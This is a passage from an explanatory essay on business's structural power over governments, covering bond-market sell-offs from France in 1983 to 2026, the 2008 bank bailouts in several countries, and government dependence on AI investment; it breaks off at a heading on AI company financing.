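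Abizadeh considers a related objection, citing Dowding's *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003), that officials may anticipate someone's reaction only because his past actions earned him a reputation. Abizadeh answers that this is not always so, since a government can predict what a profit-seeking owner will do without knowing anything about his history.

He proposes testing instead whether the outcome would change if the beneficiary's preferences changed. A person who wants clean water and gets it from an old, reliable supply system benefits regularly but has no power over the supply, because the system would deliver water even if she wanted something else. Owners of mobile businesses do have power, because if they came to need skilled workers and preferred higher taxes that paid for education, the government would raise taxes to keep them.

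This test works well for owners who can leave. Abizadeh also applies it to a small businessman whose family responsibilities keep him where he is, but who benefits from the low tax the government sets to keep the other owners. Abizadeh says the businessman has power too, because his preferences change along with theirs when economic conditions change. But he is better described as lucky, in Barry's sense, because if he alone came to want a higher tax, he would not get it. Abizadeh argues that knowing who has power helps people decide whose preferences to try to influence, and on that basis there would be no point in trying to influence the businessman's.

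The title of Dowding's later reply to his commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, could describe the mobile owners, as well as Argentina's depositors. One small owner's willingness to leave makes almost no difference to the government, but the willingness of hundreds changes the tax.

### When officials believe a warning

To get what it wants, business sometimes has to warn the government that a measure will harm investment, and officials have to decide whether to believe it. *Structural Power and Public Policy* (Bernhagen and Bräuninger, 2005) models this as a signalling game, in which one side knows something the other does not and can choose what to tell it. Business knows more than the government about how a policy will affect investment, and it has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

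A simple version with invented numbers shows how such a game works. The government gains 4 from a new tax if investment holds up and loses 6 if investment falls. Let *h* be the probability, in officials' judgement, that investment will fall. They should adopt the tax if

4(1 − *h*) > 6*h*

which means if *h* is below 0.4. If officials start out believing that the probability is 50 percent, they drop the tax and no company has to say anything. This is the case of anticipated reactions. If they start at 30 percent, they will adopt the tax unless someone changes their minds, so the industry has a reason to speak.

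Suppose the industry knows whether investment would fall. The tax would cost it 5 if investment held up and 9 if investment fell. If warnings cost nothing, the industry will give one in either case, so officials learn nothing from it and adopt the tax. Officials can trust every warning only if a false one costs the industry at least 5, so that it gains nothing by bluffing, and a true one costs it less than 9.

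Lobbying costs about the same whether or not the warning is true, so a false warning carries a greater expected loss only if there is a penalty for being caught, such as losing officials' trust the next time. Suppose lobbying costs 1 and being caught adds a loss of 10. Bluffing stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 40 percent, because the expected loss is then 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, which equals the expected gain.

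Even if bluffs are never exposed, warnings can still have some influence. In equilibrium, the industry always warns when the danger is real and bluffs about 64 percent of the time when it is not. A warning then raises officials' estimate of the danger from 30 to 40 percent, where they are indifferent between keeping the tax and dropping it, and they drop it after one warning in five. If officials gave way more often, the industry would bluff every time and they would have no reason to listen. The industry would stop bluffing if they gave way less often, but then every warning would be true and officials should drop the tax each time.

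A bluff is hard to expose in practice, because if officials drop the tax, nobody finds out whether investment would have fallen. Evidence usually emerges only if the government tries the measure later or another government adopts it. Argentina's tax agency, for example, had to wait eleven years for evidence against the bankers' warning about deposit records. Officials have more reason to trust a warning about a measure that other countries have already tried, because they can check it. A sale of government bonds can also be more convincing than a lobbyist's warning, because sellers lose money if they are wrong about the danger.

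## Bond markets as visible cases of constraint

Most governments spend more than they collect in taxes and borrow the difference by selling bonds. Bond prices are public and change from minute to minute, so researchers can measure when and how strongly investors react to a policy, which they can rarely do for decisions about factories.

### How a fall in bond prices reaches a government

Suppose a government sells a ten-year bond for 100 and promises to pay 4 a year in interest. Soon afterwards, investors start to want a 5 percent return, because they expect more inflation or have begun to doubt the government's finances. Anyone selling the bond now has to accept about 92, because at that price the buyer earns 5 percent. This return is the bond's yield, and it rises when the price falls.

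The government still pays only 4 on the bonds it has already sold. It pays more when it borrows again, which it has to do even with a balanced budget, because old bonds mature and few governments could repay them out of taxes. The extra cost therefore builds up over several years:

extra interest in year *n* = *n* × *s* × *D* × Δ*y*

Here *D* is the debt, *s* is the share refinanced each year and Δ*y* is the rise in yields. The cost stops growing once the government has refinanced the whole debt.

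Britain's government bond market was worth £2.9 trillion in mid-2026, according to Zawya's *UK's Burnham vows discipline on fiscal rules he may need to bend*. If the government refinanced a tenth of that each year, to take a round number, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate it pays would cost £2.9 billion in the first year, £11.6 billion in the fourth and £29 billion from the tenth. Official forecasts in March 2026 gave the government £24 billion to spare under its own budget rules in 2029/30. The fourth-year cost would use up almost half of that margin, even without any new borrowing. If the government had to refinance a third of the debt each year, it would pay £9.7 billion more in the first year and the full £29 billion in the third. Two states with the same debt can therefore depend on investors to very different degrees, because one has to refinance sooner than the other.

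Households and companies notice a rise in yields long before the government's own interest bill has grown much, so voters can feel the effects early. Hindustan Times' *An alarmed bond market gets the Trump administration to act again* explains that American mortgage rates follow the yield on ten-year government bonds, and that companies also pay more to borrow, including for the data centres behind much of the country's growth in 2026.

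As in Lindblom's account of the market, investors do not have to coordinate for any of this to happen.

### France, 1981–83

After François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, his government nationalized banks and industrial companies, raised welfare benefits, shortened the working week and introduced a tax on wealth. The budget and trade deficits quickly worsened, according to Citéco, a French museum of economics.

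The pressure appeared mainly in the exchange rate. France belonged to the European Monetary System (EMS), whose members kept their currencies within narrow bands against one another. When people sold francs, the government had to buy them with its foreign reserves, raise interest rates or devalue. It devalued three times, in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983. The German mark rose each time, so the three changes together made it about 30 percent more expensive in francs.

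The government changed course in two steps. It froze wages and spending in June 1982 (Phenomenal World, 2021). On 21 March 1983, Mitterrand decided to keep the franc in the EMS and cut spending, and two days later he publicly endorsed an austerity plan.

Some of the pressure on the franc came from trade rather than from investors who distrusted a socialist government. France was importing more than it exported, and importers sell francs to pay foreign suppliers whatever their politics. Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989), in *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, used Bank of France statistics to measure speculative and ordinary capital movements alongside the external deficit. Other governments also had leverage, because France needed its partners' agreement to devalue. Mitterrand gave commitments, notably to West Germany, to strengthen the franc.

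Mitterrand could also have left the EMS, as some on the left wanted. The franc would probably have fallen further and imports would have cost more, but the government could have kept more of its programme. For months, advisers who favoured stimulus had competed with those who favoured austerity to persuade him. The usual explanation at the time was that international conditions forced France to put its European commitments ahead of radical reform, according to *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, while most later commentators have blamed betrayal or incompetence. Pressure on the franc forced Mitterrand to decide by a certain date but left him a choice, which his advisers and his commitment to Europe helped to settle.

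### Britain, September and October 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. The yield on 30-year British government bonds (gilts) rose by more than a percentage point in four days. It reached 5.1 percent on 28 September, then fell below 4 percent the same day after the Bank of England said it would buy long-dated gilts, according to IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market*.

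Many of the sellers had no choice. Pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to hold more gilts than their investors' money could buy. When yields rose, the funds had to post more collateral, so they sold gilts to raise cash. Their sales pushed prices down again, which led to more collateral demands. The Bank of England economist Gabor Pinter traced this sequence in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023) and found that firms in the LDI, pension and insurance sector that were more exposed to collateral demands before the crisis sold more gilts during it. LDI firms sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70 percent of the sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*.

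The Bank thought the danger was immediate. Jon Cunliffe, its deputy governor, told a parliamentary committee that 30-year inflation-linked gilts had just had their five largest daily moves in data going back to 2000, according to City AM's *Truss mini-budget sparked five worst days on UK debt market on record*. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Wolf Street's *Bank of England Explains Why Intervention Wasn't Pivot to QE* (2022), that some funds would probably have had to start winding up the next morning. Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), written by Bank staff, divides the fall in gilt prices between LDI selling and other causes. It concludes that the forced sales produced large discounts, and that LDI selling might have accounted for more of the fall if the Bank had not intervened.

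The fall in yields on 28 September supports them. It was about as large as the rise since Kwarteng's announcement, although the tax cuts were still government policy that evening. The fall doesn't prove that forced selling caused the entire rise, because the promise of a large new buyer would have raised gilt prices anyway. The day before Kwarteng spoke, the Bank had also confirmed that it would start selling gilts from its own holdings, and interest rates were rising around the world.

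On 3 October Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. Gilts were calmer by then and members of his own party were threatening to vote against the plan, so the party probably influenced him more than investors did. Investor pressure fits the later reversals better. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bank's purchases as a temporary and targeted backstop, and the Bank ended them on 14 October as planned. Yields had risen again as that date approached. Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed Kwarteng the same day, and on 17 October his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation three days later. By the end of the month the 30-year yield was below 4 percent again.

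### The American tariff pause of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) yielded about 4.2 percent at the time. The yield fell to 4 percent by 4 April, according to the Kent Clark Center's *The Treasury Market*, and then rose sharply. The Daily Upside's *Tariff pause not enough to halt bond market* reported that it touched 4.5 percent on 9 April. That day Trump suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days, about 13 hours after they took effect.

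Investors usually buy Treasuries, which they consider safe, when share prices fall. This time they sold both shares and Treasuries, which suggests that they had become less willing to hold American assets in general. But some hedge funds that had borrowed to buy Treasuries may have had to sell, as the LDI funds did in Britain. NBC Miami also mentions unconfirmed speculation that China was selling.

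The evidence of why Trump paused the tariffs is unusually direct. He called the bond market "very tricky" and said that people were getting "queasy". Two days later, before yields had settled, the Harvard economist Jeremy Stein (2025) wrote that there could be "little doubt" that worries about bonds had driven the pause, and he pointed to weak demand at a Treasury auction. Trump had also tolerated several days of falling share prices before yields jumped, which fits the headline of Fortune's *Trump didn't care that the stock market was crashing* (2025). But business leaders were also lobbying hard for a reversal, according to InvestmentNews' *Bond markets are reacting violently to tariff pause*, and their complaints probably peaked as the tariffs took effect.

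Trump gave up only part of the policy, keeping a 10 percent tariff on all trading partners and raising the rate on China to 125 percent. The pause lowered yields only briefly. The ten-year yield was 4.48 percent on 11 April and fell to about 4.17 percent by the end of the month. It was above 4.5 percent again in mid-May, when Scheid (2025) attributed the new sell-off to tariff threats, inflation fears and the prospect of high interest rates.

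### Three bond sell-offs in 2026

Investors influenced Andy Burnham's policies before he became prime minister. Burnham, a Labour politician, had said that Britain should not be "in hock" to the bond markets and should borrow more for housing and defence. In May 2026 he announced he would stand for Parliament, which made him the likely next prime minister. Gilt yields jumped and the pound fell. A few days later his spokesperson ruled out any change to the government's borrowing rules, including the defence exemption he had suggested weeks before. Pound Sterling Live's *Pound Sterling in Strong Comeback As Burnham Commits to Fiscal Rules* treats this as a surrender to investors. But he also had to win over his party and the voters, and rivals could have used a falling pound against him.

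Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. Despite his promise, the ten-year gilt yield rose from about 4.6 percent in June to more than 5 percent at the end of July. Watts (2026), in *Bond Watch*, attributes the rise mostly to wider events, because American and European yields moved similarly. Someone looking only at British yields would have concluded that investors did not believe him.

Japan's government did not back down when bond yields rose. In January 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to suspend the 8 percent tax on food for two years. The ten-year yield rose by 0.185 percentage points in two days to 2.38 percent, a 27-year high, according to Zawya's *Japan may struggle to calm markets tripped up by Takaichi's taboo tax cut*. The 40-year yield passed 4 percent for the first time, Bloomberg's *Japan bond yields hit new highs as investors fret over fiscal policy* (2026) reported.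 But Takaichi was campaigning for an election on 8 February and could hardly withdraw a popular promise. Japanese pension funds had also borrowed less than British ones, so there was less risk of forced selling. In October parliament began debating a bill to start the tax cut in April, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi says consumption tax cut will not be extended for economic reasons*.

In the United States, the ten-year yield rose from 3.97 percent before the war with Iran began in February to more than 4.70 percent in August. Investors were worried about oil prices and inflation as well as government debt, which reached $40 trillion that month. The Treasury responded by raising its purchases of its own long-dated bonds from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation. The 30-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points but regained most of that the next day, according to The Irish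 Times' *US long-term bonds slide as Bessent intervention fails to soothe investors* (2026). Several analysts said that only lower spending or higher taxes would have a lasting effect, but the government did not change its budget plans.

| Episode | Bond | Yield before | High | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | 30-year | Under 4% | 5.1% | Most tax cuts cancelled |
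| United States, April 2025 | 10-year | About 4.2% | 4.5% | Most higher tariffs suspended |
| Japan, January 2026 | 10-year | About 2.2% | 2.38% | Tax cut kept, bill in parliament by October |
| United States, February–August 2026 | 10-year | 3.97% | Above 4.70% | Budget plans unchanged |

The size of a rise in yields does not predict how the government responds. American yields rose more in 2026 than in April 2025, but over six months instead of a few days. The 2026 rise also had several causes, whereas Trump could undo the obvious cause of the 2025 rise with a single announcement.

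Another American case involved shares more than bonds. In January 2026 Trump dropped a threat of tariffs on eight European allies that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, after US share prices had their largest fall since October. AP's *Stock market cuts through to Trump on Greenland* (2026) credits investors with the reversal, while Trump credited the outline of a deal. Treasuries had also fallen, but a slump in Japanese bonds contributed to that fall.

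### Which policies investors watch

The political scientist Layna Mosley reported in a 2000 article and a 2003 book that investors in rich democracies look closely at a few figures, chiefly inflation and the government's deficit, and pay much less attention to how a government divides its spending or whom it taxes. She recalls in *Room to Move* (2019) that her dissertation examined the belief, held by some scholars in the 1990s, that financial markets disliked left-leaning governments in general.

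In *Governments and the Markets*, Mosley describes the influence of financial markets on the governments of rich countries as "strong but narrow". Investors do not expect a rich country to default, so they mainly need to know whether inflation or a falling currency will reduce the value of their repayments. Gathering more information would take time and add little. Default is a real possibility in many developing countries, so investors look at a wider range of policies there, and governments have less freedom. *Globalisation and the state*, a later review of research, also found that global markets had not removed the differences between countries' policies.

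Britain in 2026 offers a less systematic test. Burnham's plans included a large public housing programme, a cap on bus fares and a tax cut on household electricity. Watts wrote that bond markets cared less about the merits of such plans than about how the government would pay for them. In its October budget the government increased spending in the early years and left itself a smaller margin of £15 billion under its fiscal rules, yet markets stayed calm. In Investment Week's *U.K. Budget*, an investor says the margin matters less than the deficit over the next year and the number of gilts the government has to sell. This fits Mosley's finding, but the budget was also small and contained few surprises, so investors had little reason to react.

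The tariffs of 2025 are harder to reconcile with the idea that investors watch a short list of indicators, because investors reacted strongly to a trade policy. They may have reacted because tariffs raise prices, and inflation is on the list. But if any policy that affects inflation can matter to investors, the list is short only in normal times.

Even a narrow constraint can rule out many policies. Labour promised in 2024 not to raise taxes on working people, and the International Monetary Fund warned in May 2026 that Britain had little room left to raise taxes. If investors also prevent more borrowing, the government can build many more houses only by cutting other spending, although no investor objects to houses. Investors are only partly responsible for this, since Labour chose to make the tax promise.

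### What the famous episodes leave out

Truss's tax cuts are a good case to study because they were announced on a known date, investors' reaction could be measured in bond prices, and the government then reversed itself. They are also unusual, because a more cautious prime minister would have dropped the budget before announcing it. If ministers always anticipated investors' reactions correctly, investors would constrain every budget without any episode like this one. A country that has gone twenty years without a bond sell-off may therefore have very cautious ministers, or it may hardly depend on investors.

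Writers also tend to remember episodes where the government gave way. Anyone who studied only Truss and the tariff pause would conclude that investors nearly always win. Adding Japan and the American sell-off of 2026 corrects some of this bias, but still leaves out policies that ministers abandoned in private. Burnham's exemption for defence spending is known only because he had mentioned it in an interview.

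Japan shows how hard it is to infer such private caution from what governments do. Past Japanese governments avoided even hinting at a cut in the consumption tax for fear of a bond sell-off, according to Zawya. Yet for years, until 2024, the Bank of Japan held down long-term yields by buying bonds, which Zawya says let politicians plan large spending programmes without worrying about yields. If fear of investors had been the main obstacle to a tax cut, politicians should have been more likely to promise one before 2024 than after. Takaichi promised one afterwards, which suggests that earlier governments had other reasons for avoiding a cut too, such as needing the revenue for an ageing population.

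A central bank can interrupt the mechanism by creating money to buy bonds. The Bank of Japan still owned about half of the government's bonds in early 2026. But creating money can raise inflation and weaken the currency. The Bank of England was trying to reduce inflation in 2022, which gave it a reason to stop buying gilts after little more than two weeks. France could not have used this method freely in 1983, because extra francs would have made it harder to maintain the exchange rate Mitterrand had decided to defend.

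## The 2008 bank bailouts and firms a state cannot let fail

Investors in government bonds affect policy through thousands of separate sales. In the autumn of 2008, by contrast, governments depended on a few banks they could name and had only days to decide what to do about each.

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Soon afterwards the American government rescued the insurer AIG, and regulators closed the bank Washington Mutual. In Britain the government nationalized Bradford & Bingley and waived competition rules so that Lloyds could merge with HBOS, which was close to collapse.

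Trouble spreads quickly between banks because they have little money of their own. Before the crisis, British banks' capital, the part of their funding that belongs to shareholders, had fallen to 2.5 percent of their assets (Bell and Hindmoor, 2017, *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*). A bank with that little capital is insolvent once its assets lose 2.5 percent of their value. Lenders who suspect such a loss stop renewing their loans, so the bank has to sell assets quickly. These sales push down prices, which hurts other banks that own similar assets. Companies then find it harder to borrow. In 2006–07, bank loans supplied about 80 percent of the funds for new business investment in Britain.

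A systemically critical actor is a firm whose failure or withdrawal would stop much of the economy or the state from working. Proposals to rescue AI companies rest on the claim that some of them have become systemically critical. A government depends on such a firm differently from how it depends on investment in general. When investors lose confidence, spending on new factories falls over months, and other investors may make up some of the loss. In 2008, by contrast, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was running out of cash, and nobody could have replaced it in a weekend. Its collapse would have done the damage without anyone choosing to withhold anything.

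Although Britain depended heavily on RBS, the bank had almost no leverage over the terms of its rescue. It needed the Bank of England's cash to survive, and its chief executive, Fred Goodwin, reportedly compared the talks to "a drive-by shooting, not a negotiation". The government removed Goodwin, since the bank could keep processing payments and making loans without him.

### The American and British rescues

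Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* distinguishes two kinds of help. Banks welcome cheap central bank loans and government guarantees of their debts. They dislike selling shares to the government, because existing shareholders lose value, officials may interfere in management, and the sale reveals that the bank needed rescuing. A healthy bank will therefore refuse state capital if it can, which leaves the government owning shares only in the weakest banks.

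Culpepper and Reinke argue that the American government got a better deal from its bank bailout than Britain did. The American government put $125 billion into the nine largest banks, including healthy ones, and dismissed none of their chief executives. Britain put $111 billion into RBS and Lloyds/HBOS and removed the heads of both. Many observers concluded instead that Wall Street had captured the American government and that Britain had been tougher.

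The chief executives of nine American banks met Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson and the main regulators on 13 October 2008. The head of Wells Fargo, which was healthy, complained that he should not have to discuss bailing out the others. Paulson replied, "Your regulator is sitting right there", and warned that the regulator would declare Wells Fargo short of capital and that the bank would then be unable to raise money privately. All nine banks took the bailout money.

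The British government also wanted every large bank to take part, but HSBC refused and threatened to sue. According to John Gieve, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, HSBC sent the head of its British business to meetings with the chancellor instead of its chief executive or chairman.

HSBC was no healthier than the American banks that gave in. Its market value fell 14 percent between the start of 2007 and October 2008, compared with 13 percent for JP Morgan and 7 percent for Wells Fargo. But HSBC earned only about 20 percent of its profits in Britain, whereas JP Morgan earned about 75 percent of its income in the United States and Wells Fargo earned all of its income there. American regulators could therefore seriously damage the future earnings of JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, while British regulators had no such power over HSBC.

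Britain also asked for a higher dividend than the United States, 12 percent rather than 5 percent, so HSBC might have found the offer too expensive. Culpepper and Reinke reply that the American government also took warrants, which let it buy more shares over the next ten years at their late September 2008 price. If that price was $20 and the share later rose to $30, each warrant would be worth $10. Warrants in a bank that never recovered would be worth nothing. The warrants therefore cost healthy banks the most, and made the overall price of state capital similar for healthy banks in the two countries.

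Barclays is a harder case because it did much of its business in Britain yet also avoided state capital. It raised money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi on worse terms than the government had offered. Culpepper and Reinke argue that it could refuse state capital only because HSBC had already defeated the plan to include everyone. But foreign investors also gave Barclays an alternative that did not depend on where it earned its profits.

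### What the taxpayers gained and lost

The American programme made a profit of $8–10 billion on its investments in banks. Warrants in the nine large banks brought in over $4 billion. Of this, $3 billion came from Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, none of which had needed the capital.

Britain sold its last shares in RBS, by then renamed NatWest, on 30 May 2025, according to HM Treasury's *EST letter to TSC on NatWest Exit* (2025). The government had put in £45.5 billion and got back £35 billion from share sales, dividends and fees, a loss of £10.5 billion. It made £900 million on Lloyds, as FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* (2025) reports. The combined loss of £9.6 billion, which leaves out the interest on the money the government borrowed, is close to the £12 billion that Culpepper and Reinke had expected.

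American taxpayers did better than British taxpayers, but HSBC's refusal explains only a small part of the difference. If Britain had earned as much from warrants in HSBC as the United States earned from all three healthy banks, it would have received roughly £2 billion and still lost more than £7 billion. All of the British loss came from RBS, which was in such poor condition that no agreement with another bank would have made it a good investment. Whether healthy banks had to take part is therefore a better measure of their power than the government's final profit or loss.

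### Outside options and mutual dependence

An outside option is what an actor still has if it refuses the deal a government offers. HSBC earned most of its profits outside Britain, so it could refuse and live with hostile regulators without leaving the country or even threatening to.

Suppose a bank makes a profit of 100 a year, accepting state capital would cost it 5 a year, and an angry regulator could cut its domestic profits by a tenth if it refused. A bank that earns all its profits at home would lose 10 by refusing, so it accepts, while one that earns a fifth of them at home would lose only 2, so it refuses. In this invented example, the two choices cost the same when half the profits are domestic.

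Culpepper and Reinke use this idea to separate the question of whether a firm's power is structural or instrumental from the question of whether the firm has to do anything to use it. Earlier writers had combined the two.

| | Used deliberately | Works automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | Lobbying, campaign donations | Sympathetic officials, hopes of a later job in banking |
| Structural power | Outside option | Fear of disinvestment |

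Lindblom and Block described automatic structural power, but HSBC's was intentional, in Culpepper and Reinke's term, because British officials learned what the bank could do only when it refused to join their bailout plan. If they had foreseen the refusal, they would probably have left HSBC out from the start.

The case also qualifies Hacker and Pierson's view that lobbying decides the details of policy. Which banks took part in the British bailout was one such detail, and HSBC's position in the world economy decided it. Lobbying does not explain this well, because American banks had more access to their Treasury than British banks had to theirs and still could not refuse to take part.

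Culpepper later wrote that HSBC was powerful because it didn't need Britain much, rather than because Britain needed it so much. He treats structural power as mutual dependence. How much a country needs its banks affects how much it spends on saving them, and Culpepper notes that countries with larger financial sectors had larger bailouts relative to GDP. How much a healthy bank needs the country affects whether it has to share the cost.

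A simpler explanation for HSBC's success is that the government had no legal power to take a stake in a sound bank, as a senior British minister told Culpepper and Reinke. But Paulson relied on a threat from regulators, and British regulators, who also supervised HSBC, could have made a similar one. They may have held back because they knew the threat would not work, as Culpepper and Reinke believe, or because they were unwilling to call a sound bank weak during a panic. Treasury papers showing whether ministers considered such a threat, and if so why they rejected it, would help settle the question.

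### France and Germany

Culpepper and Reinke extended the comparison to France and Germany. The figures for taxpayers are estimates from 2013.

| Country | Share of income earned at home | All major banks took state capital? | Gain or loss to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | +$8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel 94%, BNP Paribas 47% | Yes | +$1 billion |
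| Britain | HSBC 22% | No | −$14 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | −$55 billion |

The German government also wanted a scheme for the whole industry. But Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, said publicly it would be a shame to admit needing taxpayers' money. Only the weakest banks, including Hypo Real Estate and Commerzbank, then joined the voluntary programme. In France, Crédit Mutuel did not need capital either, but someone involved told an interviewer that it "got its arm twisted".

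Comparing the four countries helps rule out the idea that a few large banks resist more easily than many small ones. Banking was highly concentrated in both France and Britain, yet the French banks took part and HSBC did not.

BNP Paribas fits the pattern less well. It earned less than half its income in France, and *Explaining Variations in Bailout Policies* (Barnes and Wilmarth 2016) describes it as comparatively strong, yet its chairman helped design the French plan. Either a bank must earn well over half its income abroad before it can refuse help, or BNP wanted the help, but four countries are too few to tell which.

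### Woll's argument about collective inaction

The political scientist Cornelia Woll studied the same rescues in *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (2016) and concluded instead that banks gained most where they did not act together. She compares the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which both sides want to avoid a collapse but each wants the other to pay for preventing it. If the banks cannot or will not organize a joint rescue, the government has to step in with public money.

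Denmark and Ireland are her clearest comparison. Both were small economies with a housing bubble and banks that relied on foreign funding. Danish banks already had a common fund for dealing with failures. They agreed to pay into it in return for unlimited guarantees of deposits, and the state promised to help if the fund ran out. Irish banks approached their government alone or in pairs, and the state carried the whole burden. By 2011 the Danish government had made €720 million from its rescue, while Ireland had lost €35.7 billion, or 22 percent of GDP.

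Woll explains the difference between France and Germany the same way. A handful of large French banks, all run from Paris, talked to each other and to regulators every day. German banking was divided into commercial, cooperative and savings banks, each with its own associations and little loyalty to the others.

*The Power of Banks and Governments* (Reinke 2016) replied that the cause was deliberate obstruction by individual banks rather than an inability to organize. HSBC's behavior supports this view, since the bank made a clear decision and defended it. *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll* (Jensen 2016) pointed out that governments can also threaten to do nothing. The American government had failed to organize a private rescue of Lehman and then let it go bankrupt, but the panic that followed made it much harder for any government to make that threat again.

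### Where the accounts conflict

Woll disagrees most sharply with Culpepper and Reinke about the United States and Britain. Woll's 2014 book treats the American rescue as a success for the banks, whereas the British government's approach was relatively successful for the public, according to *The power of inaction review* (2016). Culpepper and Reinke reach the opposite verdict.

Culpepper and Reinke disagree with Woll partly because they use different criteria. Culpepper and Reinke ask whether healthy banks had to take state capital on terms that let taxpayers share in their recovery, as American banks did. Woll also asks whether the industry put its own money into saving weaker banks, which American banks were unwilling to do.

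Schelkle (2015), in her *Book review* of Woll's work, asks whether researchers should measure banks' power by the risk the state took on at the height of the crisis or by the final cost. Denmark and Ireland initially committed 256 and 328 percent of GDP respectively, so both gave their banks an enormous amount by the first measure, but only Ireland did by the second.

Barnes and Wilmarth think Woll gives too little weight to political influence. They argue that large American banks did not fear punishment because they had spent years donating and lobbying. They cite a study by Benjamin Blau and others, in which each dollar firms spent on lobbying was associated with about $500 of extra support from the American rescue programme. This suggests that lobbying may have affected how much individual firms received, although the largest firms both lobby more and need more help. The finding does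 not explain why Wells Fargo and JP Morgan gave in on 13 October.

The most useful cases are those where the theories make different predictions. A later French episode counts against Culpepper and Reinke. Woll reports that in 2009 the healthier French banks refused a second joint injection of capital, although they depended on the French market as much as they had a few months before. The panic had eased by then, so the government may not have pressed them as hard. Ireland is difficult for both theories to explain. By Culpepper and Reinke's reasoning, the government could have dictated terms to the banks, which were all in desperate need. Barnes and Wilmarth point out that, by Woll's reasoning, such weak banks should have been willing to cooperate. Schelkle blames incompetence, and Woll mentions that the banks deceived the government about their condition.

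To decide between the theories, researchers would need a record of what governments asked of each bank, what they threatened, and how the bank replied. The bailouts' final costs cannot replace such a record, because they also depend on how bad the banks' loans were.

### Why British rules tightened afterwards

After the crisis, British regulators made banks hold much more capital, a change the banks might have been expected to block if they had been so powerful during it. Between the end of 2011 and 2015, the banks' highest-quality capital rose from 7 to more than 11 percent of their risk-weighted assets, about 2 percentage points above the new international standard.

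The banks had warned that this would reduce lending. An international lobby group claimed in 2010 that raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would lead to nine million fewer jobs in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 2015. Ministers at first took such warnings seriously because they needed bank lending for the recovery.

Bell and Hindmoor argue that officials then changed their minds about what banks needed to lend. Banks described capital as money they had to set aside, but Bank of England officials answered that it is a source of funds that a bank can lend just as it lends deposits. They accepted that borrowing was cheaper for banks than raising capital, but said this was largely because lenders expected the state to rescue them. A bank the state could not let fail therefore received a subsidy without asking for it. More capital would reduce the subsidy, which would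 cost the bank's owners money but need not hurt the economy. By 2013 the banks had stopped arguing that higher capital requirements would reduce lending.

Other changes also helped. In 2011 the government set up a committee inside the Bank of England to monitor financial stability, and ministers could not veto its decisions. The Bank's staff grew from 1,900 in 2009 to 3,600 in 2014. The public was also hostile to banks, particularly after the 2012 scandal over their manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate.

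Britain depended on bank lending much as before, because businesses still got most of their outside finance from banks. Economic recovery does not explain the timing well either, because lending was still contracting when officials began to challenge the banks' argument. But the crisis had shown how much a bank failure could cost. A government that cannot let its banks fail has a strong reason to make failure less likely, whatever it believes about lending. For the same reason, regulators now score large banks by the damage their collapse would do. Bell and Hindmoor's evidence does not separate this motive from the change in economic ideas, and both probably mattered.

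The banks still won some arguments. HSBC and Standard Chartered complained about a tax on banks' borrowing and repeated earlier threats to move abroad. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, cut that tax but added another on bank profits. He did not change the capital rules. HSBC could have moved abroad over either issue, so its ability to leave does not explain why it got its way on the tax but not on the capital rules. Part of the reason may be that Osborne could change a tax himself, while an independent committee controlled much of the policy on capital.

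## Government dependence on AI investment

Lindblom's argument applies with little change to the companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence, because their owners expect a profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The American government cannot order the companies to spend this money, but it would be affected if they stopped.

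### What the United States would lose

The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of American GDP, accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates the country's dependence on AI because the category includes ordinary office computers and much of the equipment is imported. If imported chips make up 70 percent of a server's price, buying the server adds its full price to investment but only 30 percent of that to GDP. Furman also thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth in other industries might have made up roughly half of the loss. That growth would take time, however, and a government facing an election might not be able to wait for it.

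Share prices fall faster than GDP. The AI chip designer Nvidia made up 8 percent of the S&P 500 index in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), and tens of millions of Americans hold that index in their retirement plans. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell nearly 12 percent from its record on 6 October to 5 November.

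Debt has changed the risk most. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a fall in prices need not spread through the financial system. Losses on debt spread more easily, because lenders who lose money may be unable to pay their own debts. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts Gourinchas's assessment with the fund's warning a year later. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that by then the largest cloud companies accounted for 10 percent of the investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, up from less than 1 percent in 2024.

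### How AI companies finance one another

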